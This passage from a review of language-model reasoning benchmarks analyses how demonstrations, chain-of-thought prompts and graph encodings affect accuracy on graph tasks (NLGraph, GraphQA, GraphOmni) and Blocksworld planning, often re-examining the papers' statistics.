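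More surprisingly, zero-shot prompts generally beat answer-only demonstrations on matching and Hamilton path, by 1.00 to 10.48 percentage points. A 1.00-point gap amounts to two or three problems, too few to be meaningful by itself. The 10.48-point gap is too large to dismiss, but it must come from matching, because it equals 22 of the 210 hard matching problems and no whole number of Hamilton path problems produces it. The losses on Hamilton path, the task that later papers usually cite, were therefore smaller than 10.48 points.

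Chain-of-thought demonstrations did not help on Hamilton path either. Accuracy was 40.0% on easy graphs and 8.0% on hard ones, both below the zero-shot prompt. GPT-4's printed answers suggest why. Each one starts at some node and keeps moving along an edge to an unvisited node until it has visited them all, without ever reaching a dead end. In a graph with twenty nodes, a walk built this way often reaches a node whose neighbours have all been visited, and the solver has to back up and try another branch. A model that has seen only walks without dead ends has no example of backing up, and the easiest way to continue the pattern is to move along an edge that isn't there.

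### More demonstrations on Hamilton path

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations on the Hamilton path problem. They report that accuracy did not trend upwards as the number grew and stayed below the zero-shot score for both easy and hard graphs, though they plot the results without a table of values. In their introduction, they write that adding demonstrations may be counterproductive.

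Accuracy that fails to rise as demonstrations are added is weaker evidence of harm than accuracy that falls. On the hard graphs, accuracy also had little room to fall. If it is near 8%, about 16 of the 200 problems are correct, and the typical chance deviation is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 1.9 percentage points. A real change of a point or two per demonstration, in either direction, would therefore be hard to detect. The easy graphs, with 150 problems and accuracy near 40%, leave more room for a decline but have a larger chance deviation, about 4 points.

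The added demonstrations appear to have contained only answers, though the NLGraph paper never says so outright. This matters because Tang and colleagues cite the result alongside their own test of worked solutions in GraphArena. The NLGraph test directly follows a comparison of zero-shot and "few-shot" prompts, and the paper uses "few-shot" for answer-only demonstrations and lists chain of thought separately. The conference slides by Wang and colleagues also separate the two, discussing chain of thought under advanced prompting and the test of more demonstrations under in-context learning.

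If that reading is right, the test compared prompts with increasing numbers of finished Hamilton paths, without showing how the paths were found. One such path is enough to teach the answer format, and further ones mostly add node numbers and edges from other graphs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this extra material may have distracted the model. The result is therefore not evidence that a third or fourth *worked* solution lowers accuracy. NLGraph does show that the model did worse on Hamilton path with five worked solutions than with none.

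GPT-4, by contrast, scored higher with demonstrations on similar tasks. AlphaNeural's *LLaMA2 7B*, a page about GraphWiz, a language model trained to solve graph problems, lists GPT-4's scores with no demonstrations and with two. Hamilton path rose from 59.3% to 75.8% and topological sort from 5.0% to 25.3%. The tasks may differ from NLGraph's in format, and some of the zero-shot scores look too low to reflect ability. On connectivity, GPT-4 scored 17.0% without demonstrations, when guessing would give about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Part of the gain probably came from answers that the grader could now parse. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that demonstrations generally lower accuracy on Hamilton path.

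### Chains and cliques

Wang and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-003 was getting many connectivity questions right without tracing any paths. A node with many edges appears often in the prompt, and in a random graph it is also more likely to be connected to the other node in the question. A model could therefore do fairly well by counting how often each node is mentioned.

They wrote two sets of 120 questions to defeat this shortcut. In the chain set, the graph consists of several separate chains, and the question names the two ends of one chain. Each end appears in only one edge, but the two are connected, so the answer is always yes. In the clique set, the graph consists of several separate clusters with many edges inside each, and the question names two nodes from different clusters. Both nodes appear often, but the answer is always no.

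| Prompt | General questions, % correct | Chain, % correct (answer yes) | Clique, % correct (answer no) | Average of chain and clique, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| Answer-only demonstrations | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 | 59.2 |
| Chain-of-thought demonstrations | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 72.5 |

Accuracy with chain-of-thought demonstrations was 44.5 points lower on the chains than on the general questions, which put it below random guessing. Zero-shot chain of thought was the worst prompt on the general questions but by far the best on the chains.

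Every chain question has the answer yes, so the 92.5% for zero-shot chain of thought might only reflect a tendency to answer yes. The answer to every clique question is no, so a model that answered yes 92.5% of the time regardless of the question would get 7.5% of them right, whereas the model got 52.5% with this prompt. It did lean towards yes, giving that answer to 111 of the 120 chain questions and at most 57 of the 120 clique questions, or up to 70% overall. This lean accounts for some of the high score on chains and some of the low score on cliques. But a model that ignored the question would average 50% over the two sets, whatever its rate of yes answers, and zero-shot chain of thought averaged 72.5%, more than either kind of demonstration.

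With chain-of-thought demonstrations, the model leaned towards no, answering yes to only about 28% of the questions in the two sets. Its 85.0% accuracy on the cliques is therefore as suspect as the 92.5% on the chains.

Each set pairs one kind of graph with one answer, so a model could do well on both by answering yes to sparse graphs and no to dense ones, without tracing any paths. Adding chain questions about the ends of different chains and clique questions about nodes in the same cluster would rule that out.

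The results also fit the original suspicion less well than they first seem to. If the model were counting mentions, it would answer yes more often on the cliques than on the chains, but with every prompt it answered yes more often on the chains. Path length may be another reason for the low chain scores. Two connected nodes in a dense random graph are usually an edge or two apart, while the ends of a chain are separated by its full length. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on shortest-path problems fell steadily as the correct path got longer. Demonstrations drawn from ordinary random graphs would mostly show short paths, and a model that imitated them might stop partway along a long one and answer no.

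### Two instructions added to the prompt

Wang and colleagues proposed two additions to chain-of-thought demonstrations. Build-a-Graph prompting adds the sentence "Let's construct a graph with the nodes and edges first" after the graph description. Algorithmic prompting adds a short description of a suitable algorithm before the demonstrations.

| Accuracy, % | Chain-of-thought demonstrations | With Build-a-Graph | With algorithm |
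|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, easy | 84.7 | 86.0 | 77.3 |
| Cycle, medium | 63.3 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Cycle, hard | 53.3 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Shortest path, easy | 63.9 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
| Shortest path, hard | 29.5 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| Hamilton path, easy | 40.0 | 38.7 | 36.7 |
| Hamilton path, hard | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 3.07% to 16.85%. These are relative gains. The larger one is the rise from 63.3% to 74.0% on medium cycle problems, which is 10.7 percentage points. The range leaves out cases where the algorithm lowered accuracy, such as the 7.3-point drop on easy cycle problems.

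Accuracy on cycle problems did improve, but from a low baseline, because chain-of-thought demonstrations had done worse there than answer-only ones. With the Build-a-Graph instruction, accuracy was 69.3% on medium and 62.0% on hard problems, compared with 70.0% and 61.0% for answer-only demonstrations. On these larger graphs, the instruction mostly recovered the accuracy lost by adding written steps. Algorithmic prompting did a little better, at 74.0% and 64.0%.

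For shortest paths, the prompt recommended depth-first search, which was a poor choice. This algorithm follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. It will find a path if one exists, but it can't guarantee that the path is the shortest until it has tried them all. The demonstrations that the prompt was meant to improve have the same weakness. Neither instruction helped with Hamilton path, where the differences in score amount to a handful of problems.

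Wang and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by replacing each instruction with a row of dots of the same length. On shortest-path problems, accuracy with dots in place of the algorithm was 66.7% on easy problems and 31.0% on hard ones, slightly higher than with the algorithm itself. Build-a-Graph gave higher accuracy than its matching dots, by 2.8 points on easy problems and 4.5 on hard ones, but the generic instruction "Examine each detail carefully" matched it on the easy problems. With about 200 problems at each level, none of these differences is clearly more than chance. Describing the nodes as cities and the edges as roads made a larger difference on easy problems than either instruction, raising accuracy with chain-of-thought demonstrations from 63.9% to 73.3%.

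## GraphQA and GraphOmni: how the written form of the graph matters

In *Talk Like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2024) systematically tested changes of wording like NLGraph's use of cities and roads. They wrote the same graphs in nine encodings, combined each with several kinds of prompt, and released the problems as the GraphQA benchmark. On one task, chain-of-thought demonstrations raised accuracy by almost 59 percentage points with one encoding and by less than three with another.

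### One graph in three encodings

The table shows the five-node graph with edges A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E and E–D in three of GraphQA's encodings.

| Encoding | Text |
|---|---|
| Adjacency | The edges are (0, 1) (0, 4) (1, 2) (2, 3) (3, 4). |
| Incident | Node 0 is connected to nodes 1 and 4. Node 1 is connected to nodes 0 and 2. Node 2 is connected to nodes 1 and 3. Node 3 is connected to nodes 2 and 4. Node 4 is connected to nodes 0 and 3. |
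| Co-authorship | James and Robert wrote a paper together. Michael and David wrote a paper together. Robert and John wrote a paper together. James and David wrote a paper together. John and Michael wrote a paper together. |

All three encodings contain the same facts, but some questions are easier to answer from one than from another. To find the degree of node 3, which is the number of edges it has, from the adjacency encoding, a model has to search the whole list for pairs that include 3. The co-authorship encoding requires the same search, but for the name Michael. The incident encoding puts all of node 3's neighbours in one sentence, but mentions every edge twice.

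Five of the other six encodings also use names, including those of characters from *South Park* and *Game of Thrones*. The sixth uses letters joined by arrows. Only the adjacency and incident encodings use numbers.

### Node degree, and a possible mismatch

The main tests used PaLM 62B, a Google model from 2022, on 500 random graphs of 5 to 20 nodes. An earlier version of the paper, *Talk like a Graph* (2023), also includes results for each encoding on the newer PaLM 2 models, the largest of which was L. All these models are now several generations old.

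| Accuracy on node degree, % | Zero-shot | Answer-only demonstrations | Chain-of-thought demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, adjacency | 12.4 | 15.4 | 71.2 |
| PaLM 62B, incident | 25.0 | 33.6 | 75.0 |
| PaLM 62B, co-authorship | 13.8 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| PaLM 2 L, adjacency | 49.6 | 61.0 | 81.4 |
| PaLM 2 L, incident | 85.0 | 82.4 | 94.6 |
| PaLM 2 L, co-authorship | 55.2 | 51.4 | 55.0 |

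With the adjacency encoding, PaLM 62B went from 62 correct answers to 356, and nearly all of the gain came from the written steps. With the co-authorship encoding, it went from 69 to 82, which could easily be chance. Some of the other encodings without numbers gained more, but at most 8.4 points, from 9.0% to 17.4% with *South Park* names. With chain-of-thought demonstrations, all seven encodings without numbers scored between 14.6% and 17.8%.

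Fatemi and colleagues suggest that numbered nodes help when the answer is also a number, because the input and output are then of the same kind. That doesn't explain why the advantage appeared only when the prompt included demonstrations. With zero-shot prompts, both models did slightly worse with the adjacency encoding than with co-authorship.

A mismatch between the encodings of the demonstrations and the question would explain this better. If every demonstration used numbered nodes, even when the question used names, the model would have had to adapt a procedure demonstrated on pairs like (2, 3) to James and Robert. Neither version of the paper specifies which encoding the demonstrations used, so this is a guess.

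When graphs were described as co-authorship networks, PaLM 2 L counted the people correctly 67.4% of the time with a zero-shot prompt but only 45.4% with answer-only demonstrations. With the adjacency encoding, which numbers the nodes from 0, it scored 100.0% and 97.6% respectively. The count of numbered nodes is always the last number plus one, so demonstrations that use numbers could teach a shortcut that doesn't work for names.

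The results for the smallest PaLM 2 model, XXS, are harder to reconcile with this explanation. On node degree, its accuracy with the co-authorship encoding rose from 10.8% to 31.2% with chain-of-thought demonstrations. With the friendship encoding, which uses the same first names but replaces "wrote a paper together" with "are friends", accuracy fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. Numbered demonstrations should have affected the two encodings about equally. Writing the demonstrations in each encoding and testing every version on questions in each encoding would settle the matter, but Fatemi and colleagues did not do this.

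The best encoding also depended on the model. GPT-3.5, tested only with zero-shot prompts, scored 5.4% on node degree with the adjacency encoding, 42.6% with co-authorship and 66.4% with incident.

### Tasks where demonstrations lowered accuracy

Averaged over the nine encodings, demonstrations helped PaLM 62B on some tasks and hurt it on others.

| Average accuracy, % | Zero-shot | Answer-only demonstrations | Chain-of-thought demonstrations | Zero-shot chain of thought |
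|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an edge between two nodes? | 44.5 | 36.8 | 42.8 | 33.5 |
| Is there a cycle? | 76.0 | 37.4 | 58.0 | 32.3 |
| Is there a path between two nodes? | 84.9 | 79.4 | 45.2 | 73.5 |
| List a node's neighbours | 14.7 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| Length of the shortest path | 11.5 | 22.7 | 38.6 | 33.6 |
| Maximum flow | 12.2 | 10.8 | 45.0 | 37.9 |
| Number of triangles | 1.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 12.7 |

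Answer-only demonstrations lowered accuracy most on the cycle question, from 76.0% to 37.4%. But 82% of the graphs contained a cycle, so always answering yes would have scored 82%. Even the zero-shot prompt scored below this majority-answer baseline.

PaLM 62B does seem to have answered yes almost regardless of the graph. In a separate test, its zero-shot accuracy was 91.7% on complete graphs, where every pair of nodes has an edge, and 5.9% on chains, which never contain a cycle. Assuming every answer was yes or no, it answered yes for 92% of the complete graphs and 94% of the chains. With chain-of-thought demonstrations, accuracy fell to 69.3% on complete graphs and rose to 19.7% on chains. On the same assumption, the model answered yes less often than before, but still more often for chains (80%) than for complete graphs (69%).

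A short calculation shows how much of the drop this could explain. Suppose a model ignores the graph and answers yes with probability *p*. Its expected accuracy is

0.82*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) = 0.18 + 0.64*p*.

An accuracy of 76.0% corresponds to *p* of about 0.91, and 37.4% to about 0.30. Demonstrations could therefore have halved accuracy just by making the model answer yes less often, without affecting its ability to find cycles. The same problem affects the question about single edges, where the more common answer was no, at 54%, and every kind of prompt had an average accuracy below that.

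The fall from 84.9% to 45.2% on the path question is less trustworthy. For each of the nine encodings, the paper reports the same score for chain-of-thought demonstrations with and without the Build-a-Graph instruction. On the other tasks the two sets of scores differ, so one column was probably copied by mistake.

Demonstrations lowered accuracy most clearly when a model had to list a node's neighbours. With the incident encoding, the model only has to find the right sentence and copy it. PaLM 62B did this correctly 53.8% of the time with a zero-shot prompt, 36.6% with answer-only demonstrations and 30.2% with chain-of-thought demonstrations. With the adjacency encoding, where the neighbours are scattered through the list, demonstrations raised its accuracy slightly, from 19.8% to about 22%. The loss with the incident encoding didn't extend to the stronger PaLM 2 L, which scored between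 85.6% and 88.0% with all three prompts.

Fatemi and colleagues also drew demonstrations at random from different types of graph, such as stars, chains and random networks. They concluded that demonstrations from other types still helped on most tasks, and that demonstrations mainly serve to explain the task. The averages only partly support this. Accuracy rose from 17.6% to 29.6% on node degree and from 23.0% to 31.7% on node count, but it improved by a point or less on two other tasks and fell by 9 points on edges and 16 points on cycles.

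Few of these figures measure hallucination directly. Most GraphQA questions ask for yes, no or a number, and the shortest-path question asks only for the length, so a model that invented a path of the right length would still be marked correct.

GraphQA also can't show how a third or fourth demonstration affects accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues varied the encoding, the wording of the question, the size of the model and the type of graph, but not the number of demonstrations. The paper doesn't give the number used, and Google Research's blog post about the work, *Talk like a graph* (2024), mentions only "a few" examples. Tang and colleagues cited GraphQA as an earlier case of accuracy falling as the number of demonstrations grew, but it supports only the weaker claim that a prompt with some demonstrations can do worse than a prompt with none.

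### GraphOmni: seven encodings and nine prompts

*GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison on newer models. It combines seven types of graph, seven encodings and nine prompts on six tasks, for a total of 241,726 questions. Every encoding numbers the nodes, so the benchmark tests how the edges are arranged but not the effect of node names. Some encodings list each node's neighbours, like GraphQA's incident encoding, and others list pairs of nodes, like its adjacency encoding. Another is a matrix of ones and zeros, and two are markup languages that use a line or more for each edge.

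Four of GraphOmni's nine prompts contain demonstrations, and each of the four has five, so GraphOmni can't show the effect of adding more either. A mismatch in encoding between the demonstrations and the question is less of a worry here, because both are written as a list of neighbours in the sample prompts that Xu and colleagues print.

GraphOmni tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and five closed ones: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model o4-mini. The table gives average accuracy on the largest graphs, which have about 20 to 30 nodes. Breadth-first order lists the nodes in the order a breadth-first search reaches them.

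| Accuracy on large graphs, % | Open: zero-shot | Open: answer-only | Open: chain-of-thought | Closed: zero-shot | Closed: answer-only | Closed: chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first order | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 23.8 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Connectivity | 64.4 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 91.3 |
| Cycle | 42.9 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| Diameter | 10.2 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 31.6 | 38.4 | 38.2 |
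| Shortest path | 22.6 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Number of triangles | 3.5 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 14.3 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

The open models gained from demonstrations on nearly every task. The closed models gained on cycles and diameter, but answer-only demonstrations lowered their accuracy on the other four tasks. Most of those losses were small compared with the variation between encodings and graph types. The most consistent loss was on breadth-first order, where accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on small, medium and large graphs. Xu and colleagues describe this as a difference between open and closed models, but their open models were also much smaller and weaker, which is a more likely explanation.

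Part of the open models' gain may have come from learning how to phrase an answer. The grading script searches for key phrases such as "yes, there is a cycle" and marks an answer wrong if it finds none. In the printed examples for breadth-first order, the zero-shot prompt doesn't mention the required phrase, but each demonstration ends with it. The open models' zero-shot accuracy on cycles was 42.9%, below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests the script missed some usable answers.

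### Better and worse worked solutions

For breadth-first order, Xu and colleagues print one demonstration from each of two prompts, both based on the same nine-node graph. The chain-of-thought version explains the first few steps and then skips to the end, noting only that the search continues "in the same manner". Its explanation also wrongly has the search reach node 8 last, although the correct answer that follows puts node 5 last.

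The other demonstration is in a prompt that begins with a description of the algorithm. It takes each of the nine nodes in turn from the queue of nodes waiting to be processed, lists that node's neighbours, and notes which ones the search has already visited.

| Closed models, breadth-first order, % | Small graphs | Medium graphs | Large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.1 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
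| Chain-of-thought demonstrations | 83.1 | 57.3 | 20.3 |
| Description of the algorithm | 83.7 | 59.6 | 22.4 |
| Description with demonstrations | 90.1 | 68.9 | 31.8 |

The description by itself made almost no difference, but adding demonstrations that followed it raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points. Both prompts with demonstrations had five, so the number of demonstrations can't explain why only one prompt helped. The complete trace is the most likely reason, although the description may have made the demonstrations easier to follow. The small open models did not benefit in the same way. On small graphs, they scored 30.6% with the description and full traces, compared with 35.5% with the incomplete solutions.

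GPT-4o's results on diameter show how the encoding and the demonstrations interact. An adjacency set lists each node's neighbours, and an edge set lists pairs of connected nodes. The third encoding in the table is based on XML, a markup language.

| GPT-4o, diameter, % | Zero-shot | Answer-only demonstrations | Chain-of-thought demonstrations | Description with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
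| Adjacency set, small graphs | 75.8 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| Edge set, small graphs | 53.1 | 41.4 | 53.1 | 79.3 |
| XML, small graphs | 62.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 80.1 |
| Adjacency set, large graphs | 51.8 | 54.2 | 60.7 | 56.0 |
| Edge set, large graphs | 20.8 | 19.6 | 23.2 | 34.5 |
| XML, large graphs | 56.0 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 63.7 |

With the adjacency set, chain-of-thought demonstrations lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.8 points on small graphs and raised it by 8.9 on large ones. The scores are consistent with totals of 256 small and 168 large graphs. If the answers for a fifth of the graphs switched between right and wrong, the threshold for statistical significance would be about 5.5 points for small graphs and 6.8 for large ones, so both changes are probably real. However, the charts contain many such comparisons, and a few would pass the threshold by chance. An experimenter who tested only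 one size could have concluded that demonstrations help GPT-4o or that they hurt it, depending on the size.

On small graphs, the description with demonstrations also nearly removed the effect of the encoding. GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy ranged from 52.0% to 75.8% across the seven encodings, but with this prompt it ranged only from 76.2% to 80.1%. On large graphs the encoding still mattered, with scores from 34.5% to 63.7%.

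These gains are a reason to interpret GPT-4o's marginal improvement in the GraphArena test cautiously, since the printed solutions there left out most of the search. If GraphOmni's diameter solutions were as thorough as its full breadth-first trace, the quality of the worked steps could explain much of the difference. The benchmarks also use different graphs and node names, so the comparison is only suggestive.

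### No best combination

Xu and colleagues found that no encoding or prompt was best in every case. Averaged over all models and prompts, the adjacency set was the best encoding for breadth-first order on large graphs, at 19.0%, and the matrix was the worst, at 5.0%. For finding cycles in graphs of that size, XML was the best, at 69.7%, and the adjacency set was the worst, at 58.0%. On shortest paths in small graphs, however, the open models scored 16.8% with XML and 51.0% with the adjacency set.

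The best prompt also depended on the task. Among the closed models, the description with demonstrations gave the highest accuracy on diameter for every graph size, but the lowest on connectivity in large graphs, at 86.8% compared with 91.9% for the description alone. Zero-shot chain of thought gave the highest accuracy on counting triangles in large graphs, at 15.5%.

Testing every combination takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues trained a small program to search for a good one, using the five open models. For each task and graph size, it tried about a quarter of the 315 combinations of encoding, prompt and model. The best one it found usually reached over 90% of the highest accuracy in the full results, but only 73% for counting triangles in large graphs.

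## Blocksworld: whether a demonstrated procedure carries over to larger problems

GraphOmni's complete search traces helped the closed models even on graphs much larger than the nine-node graph in the printed demonstration. The models may have learned breadth-first search from the traces but made mistakes when executing it, or they may only have copied the layout. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tried to find out which happens by using problems that can grow to any size but can always be solved by the same method.

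The main experiments use Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in automated planning research. Lettered blocks sit on a table, some on top of others, and the task is to list the moves that lead to a given arrangement. The four moves are picking up a block from the table, putting one down on the table, lifting one off another block (unstack), and placing one on another block (stack). The hand holds one block at a time, and a block can move only if nothing is on top of it.

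Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a stack with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. A correct plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack it on C, pick up B and stack it on A.

Blocksworld is also a kind of graph problem. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that the table can serve as a central node and each stack as a branch leading away from it. A plan that moves a covered block contradicts the facts of the problem, just as a path over a missing edge does, and a program can detect both errors.

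### Five prompts, from general to narrow

Stechly and colleagues wrote four prompts with two chain-of-thought demonstrations each and compared them with zero-shot chain of thought.

| Prompt | What it shows | Where the method applies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | only the instruction "let's think step by step" | any problem |
| Progression proof | the arrangement before and after each move, and why the rules allow the move | any planning problem |
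| General algorithm | putting every block on the table, then building the stacks from the bottom up | any Blocksworld problem |
| Stacking | finding the bottom block, then adding the others in order | all blocks start on the table and end in one stack |
| Alphabetical stacking | adding the next letter each time | the same, with the stack in alphabetical order |

The general algorithm always works, and its plans are at most twice as long as necessary. Its demonstrations use three and four blocks, while the stacking demonstrations use two and three.

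When Stechly and colleagues tested each prompt on the problems it was meant for, they found meaningful gains only on the narrowest problems, and accuracy fell as the number of blocks grew. But narrower problems are also easier, so this test can't separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the problems. They also tested most of the prompts on the same 261 stacking problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is to build one stack of 3 to 20 blocks in a stated order.

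| Accuracy on 261 stacking problems, % | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Answer-only demonstrations, general problems | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| General algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Answer-only demonstrations, stacking problems | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
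| Stacking | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt comes anywhere near GPT-4's improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%. Their own table contradicts this. The general algorithm raised GPT-4's accuracy to 51.3%, which is 134 correct plans compared with 155 for the stacking prompt. That difference of 8 points is probably real, but it is small next to the gain that the two prompts share. For GPT-4 Turbo, the two prompts are 3.5 points apart, which could be chance. Claude 3 Opus did better with the general algorithm, by 12.6 points. (The identical 37.1% for two different models may be a coincidence or a copying mistake, but GPT-4's results make the point without it.)

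The progression proof was the prompt that failed. It barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and cut Claude's from 16.4% with answer-only demonstrations to 4.6%. It is more general than the other two prompts, but unlike them, it explains only why the rules permit each move, not why the move is a good one to make next. A model could copy these explanations perfectly and still have no method for reaching the goal. The results therefore fit a simpler explanation than specificity, namely that demonstrations helped when they contained a way to choose the next move.

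GPT-4 also did more than fill in a template. The general demonstrations begin with stacks that must be taken apart, whereas the test problems begin with every block on the table. A model following the algorithm therefore has to skip the unnecessary unstacking step and start building.

### Why accuracy falls as the stacks grow

With every prompt, the models' accuracy dropped as the stacks grew taller than those in the demonstrations. Someone who has learned to stack three blocks can stack twenty, so this drop is better evidence for the view that models only match patterns.

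But accuracy would also fall if a model followed the right procedure and occasionally slipped. Suppose it places each block correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the plan. A stack of *n* blocks needs *n* − 1 placements, so the chance of success is

*p*^(*n* − 1).

If *p* were 0.95, a model would solve 90% of three-block problems and 38% of twenty-block problems. If all sizes from 3 to 20 were equally common, it would average 60%, almost exactly GPT-4's score with the stacking prompt. Three-block problems, the only size in the demonstrations, would make up about 6% of such a set, so most of GPT-4's correct plans must have been for taller stacks.

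GPT-4's error rate may not have been constant. Stechly and colleagues plot accuracy against problem size without a table of values, but they describe the drop as drastic, which suggests a steeper curve than a constant error rate would produce. Still, a decline alone isn't enough to tell whether a model never learned the procedure or carries it out unreliably.

Their test of self-consistency sampled five plans per problem from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, and Claude's rose slightly to 26.4%. For most problems, the five plans were all different, so none was the most common. A stacking problem has only one shortest solution, and a model that consistently used a wrong method would tend to repeat the same wrong plan. Five different plans look more like random slips, although the sampling settings also made the output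 more varied.

### Coin flips, letters and sums

Stechly and colleagues then gave GPT-4 Turbo longer versions of tasks that other researchers had used to show the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting. In the coin-flip task, the model reads who flipped a coin and who didn't, and must work out whether it is still heads up. In the last-letter task, it joins the last letter of each word in a list. The arithmetic problems are nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + (1))), which equals 1. The demonstrations had at most three people, words or operations, but the problems in the table had up to 28 people, 20 words or 29 operations.

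| GPT-4 Turbo, % correct | Coin flips | Last letters | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.4 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 45.6 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 95.7 | 52.5 | 56.1 | 42.8 |
| Chain-of-thought demonstrations | 98.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 69.3 |

The hint in the last column is that every intermediate result is a single digit.

The demonstrated procedure for coin-flip problems carried over well to larger ones. Accuracy was perfect for up to four people and stayed at 90% or more until 31, ten times as many as in the longest demonstration. Stechly and colleagues discount this result because the task needs little more than counting. The task is indeed easy, but solving it this way still counts as following an algorithm.

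On the last-letter and arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew. On long lists of words, the answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the demonstrations changed the style of the output without teaching a procedure. Skipping or repeating a word would produce the same kind of error.

A variant of the letter task gives a clearer case of a misunderstood procedure. The model had to take letter 1 of word 1, letter 2 of word 2, and so on. One demonstration turned "Beautiful Ash" into "bs". For "Analy Daniel", the right answer is "aa", but the printed response alternated between the two names until it had six letters. The model applied a different rule from the demonstrated one, so more careful copying wouldn't have fixed the error.

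For coin flips and last letters, the demonstrations added little to the instruction to think step by step. With demonstrations that contained errors, GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8% on coin flips and 48.2% on last letters, nearly as high as with correct ones. It evidently already had a usable method for both tasks, so they are poor tests of whether it can learn one from a prompt.

### The 118 sums

To check whether small errors were accumulating in the arithmetic problems, Stechly and colleagues listed every calculation that could occur as a step. With both numbers and the result between 1 and 9, there are 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions, or 118 in all. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models solved every one. The researchers concluded that the model had failed to learn the algorithm from the demonstrations, and that accumulating errors were not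 the problem.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because calculating a sum is only part of each step. In the demonstrated method, the model finds the innermost brackets, works out the sum inside, and copies the whole expression with the result in place of the brackets. For an expression with 29 operations, the first step means copying the remaining 28 operations and dozens of brackets without omitting any. The 118 sums test only the calculation, which is probably the easiest part.

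A small error rate per step could explain GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50.4%. If each step were right 95% of the time, a model would solve 95% of the expressions with one operation and 23% of those with 29. The test had 40 problems of each length, so the model's average would be 50.7%.

With chain-of-thought demonstrations, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 69.3% when the prompt included the hint that all intermediate results are single digits. This also suggests that the model was making mistakes in the steps. A model that did every step correctly would gain nothing from the hint, but one that had just written down 14 could tell that something was wrong. The hint might have helped in some other way, but the gain is hard to explain if errors played no part.

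Later experiments support accumulating error more directly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy fell over the turns of a long task. When the experimenters put wrong answers into the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in large models. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this further drop. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the task as a running sum that required a dictionary look-up and a two-digit addition at every turn. In its own tests on a similar range of Qwen3 models, the models stayed accurate when they only had to increase a counter by one. The same difference between tasks could explain why GPT-4 Turbo kept track of 30 coin flips but not 29 operations.

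*LEAD* (2026) adds that one step that a model consistently gets wrong is enough to make a long task impossible, even if the model handles all the others well. Majority voting doesn't help, because the wrong answer wins. A few such steps could therefore look like a general failure to learn the procedure.

GPT-4 Turbo may still have learned the wrong algorithm in some cases, as it seems to have done with "Analy Daniel". A better test would be to give the model partly simplified expressions of different lengths and ask for only the next step. If it got nearly all of them right, accumulated errors couldn't explain its failures on whole problems.

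### Demonstrations that show search

The title *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) is a reply to the view that language models can't plan. Sel and colleagues argue that ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations are unsuitable because they go straight from problem to solution and show no dead ends. NLGraph's Hamilton path demonstrations apparently have the same weakness.

The Blocksworld prompt has six demonstrations, each with four blocks. Two of them contain a mistake and its correction. In one, an attempt to stack D on C is followed by a note that C isn't clear and the word "Backtracking...". The solution then starts again by removing the block on top of C. The demonstrations also restate where every block is after nearly every pair of moves.

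Sel and colleagues tested these two features separately. They also tried replacing the purposeful search with random moves that ended in a correct solution.

| Accuracy on Blocksworld, % | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations | 35 | 34 | 43 | 25 |
| Search | 45 | 43 | 66 | 35 |
| Random search | 44 | 44 | 67 | 35 |
| Search, positions restated | 84 | 73 | 84 | 80 |
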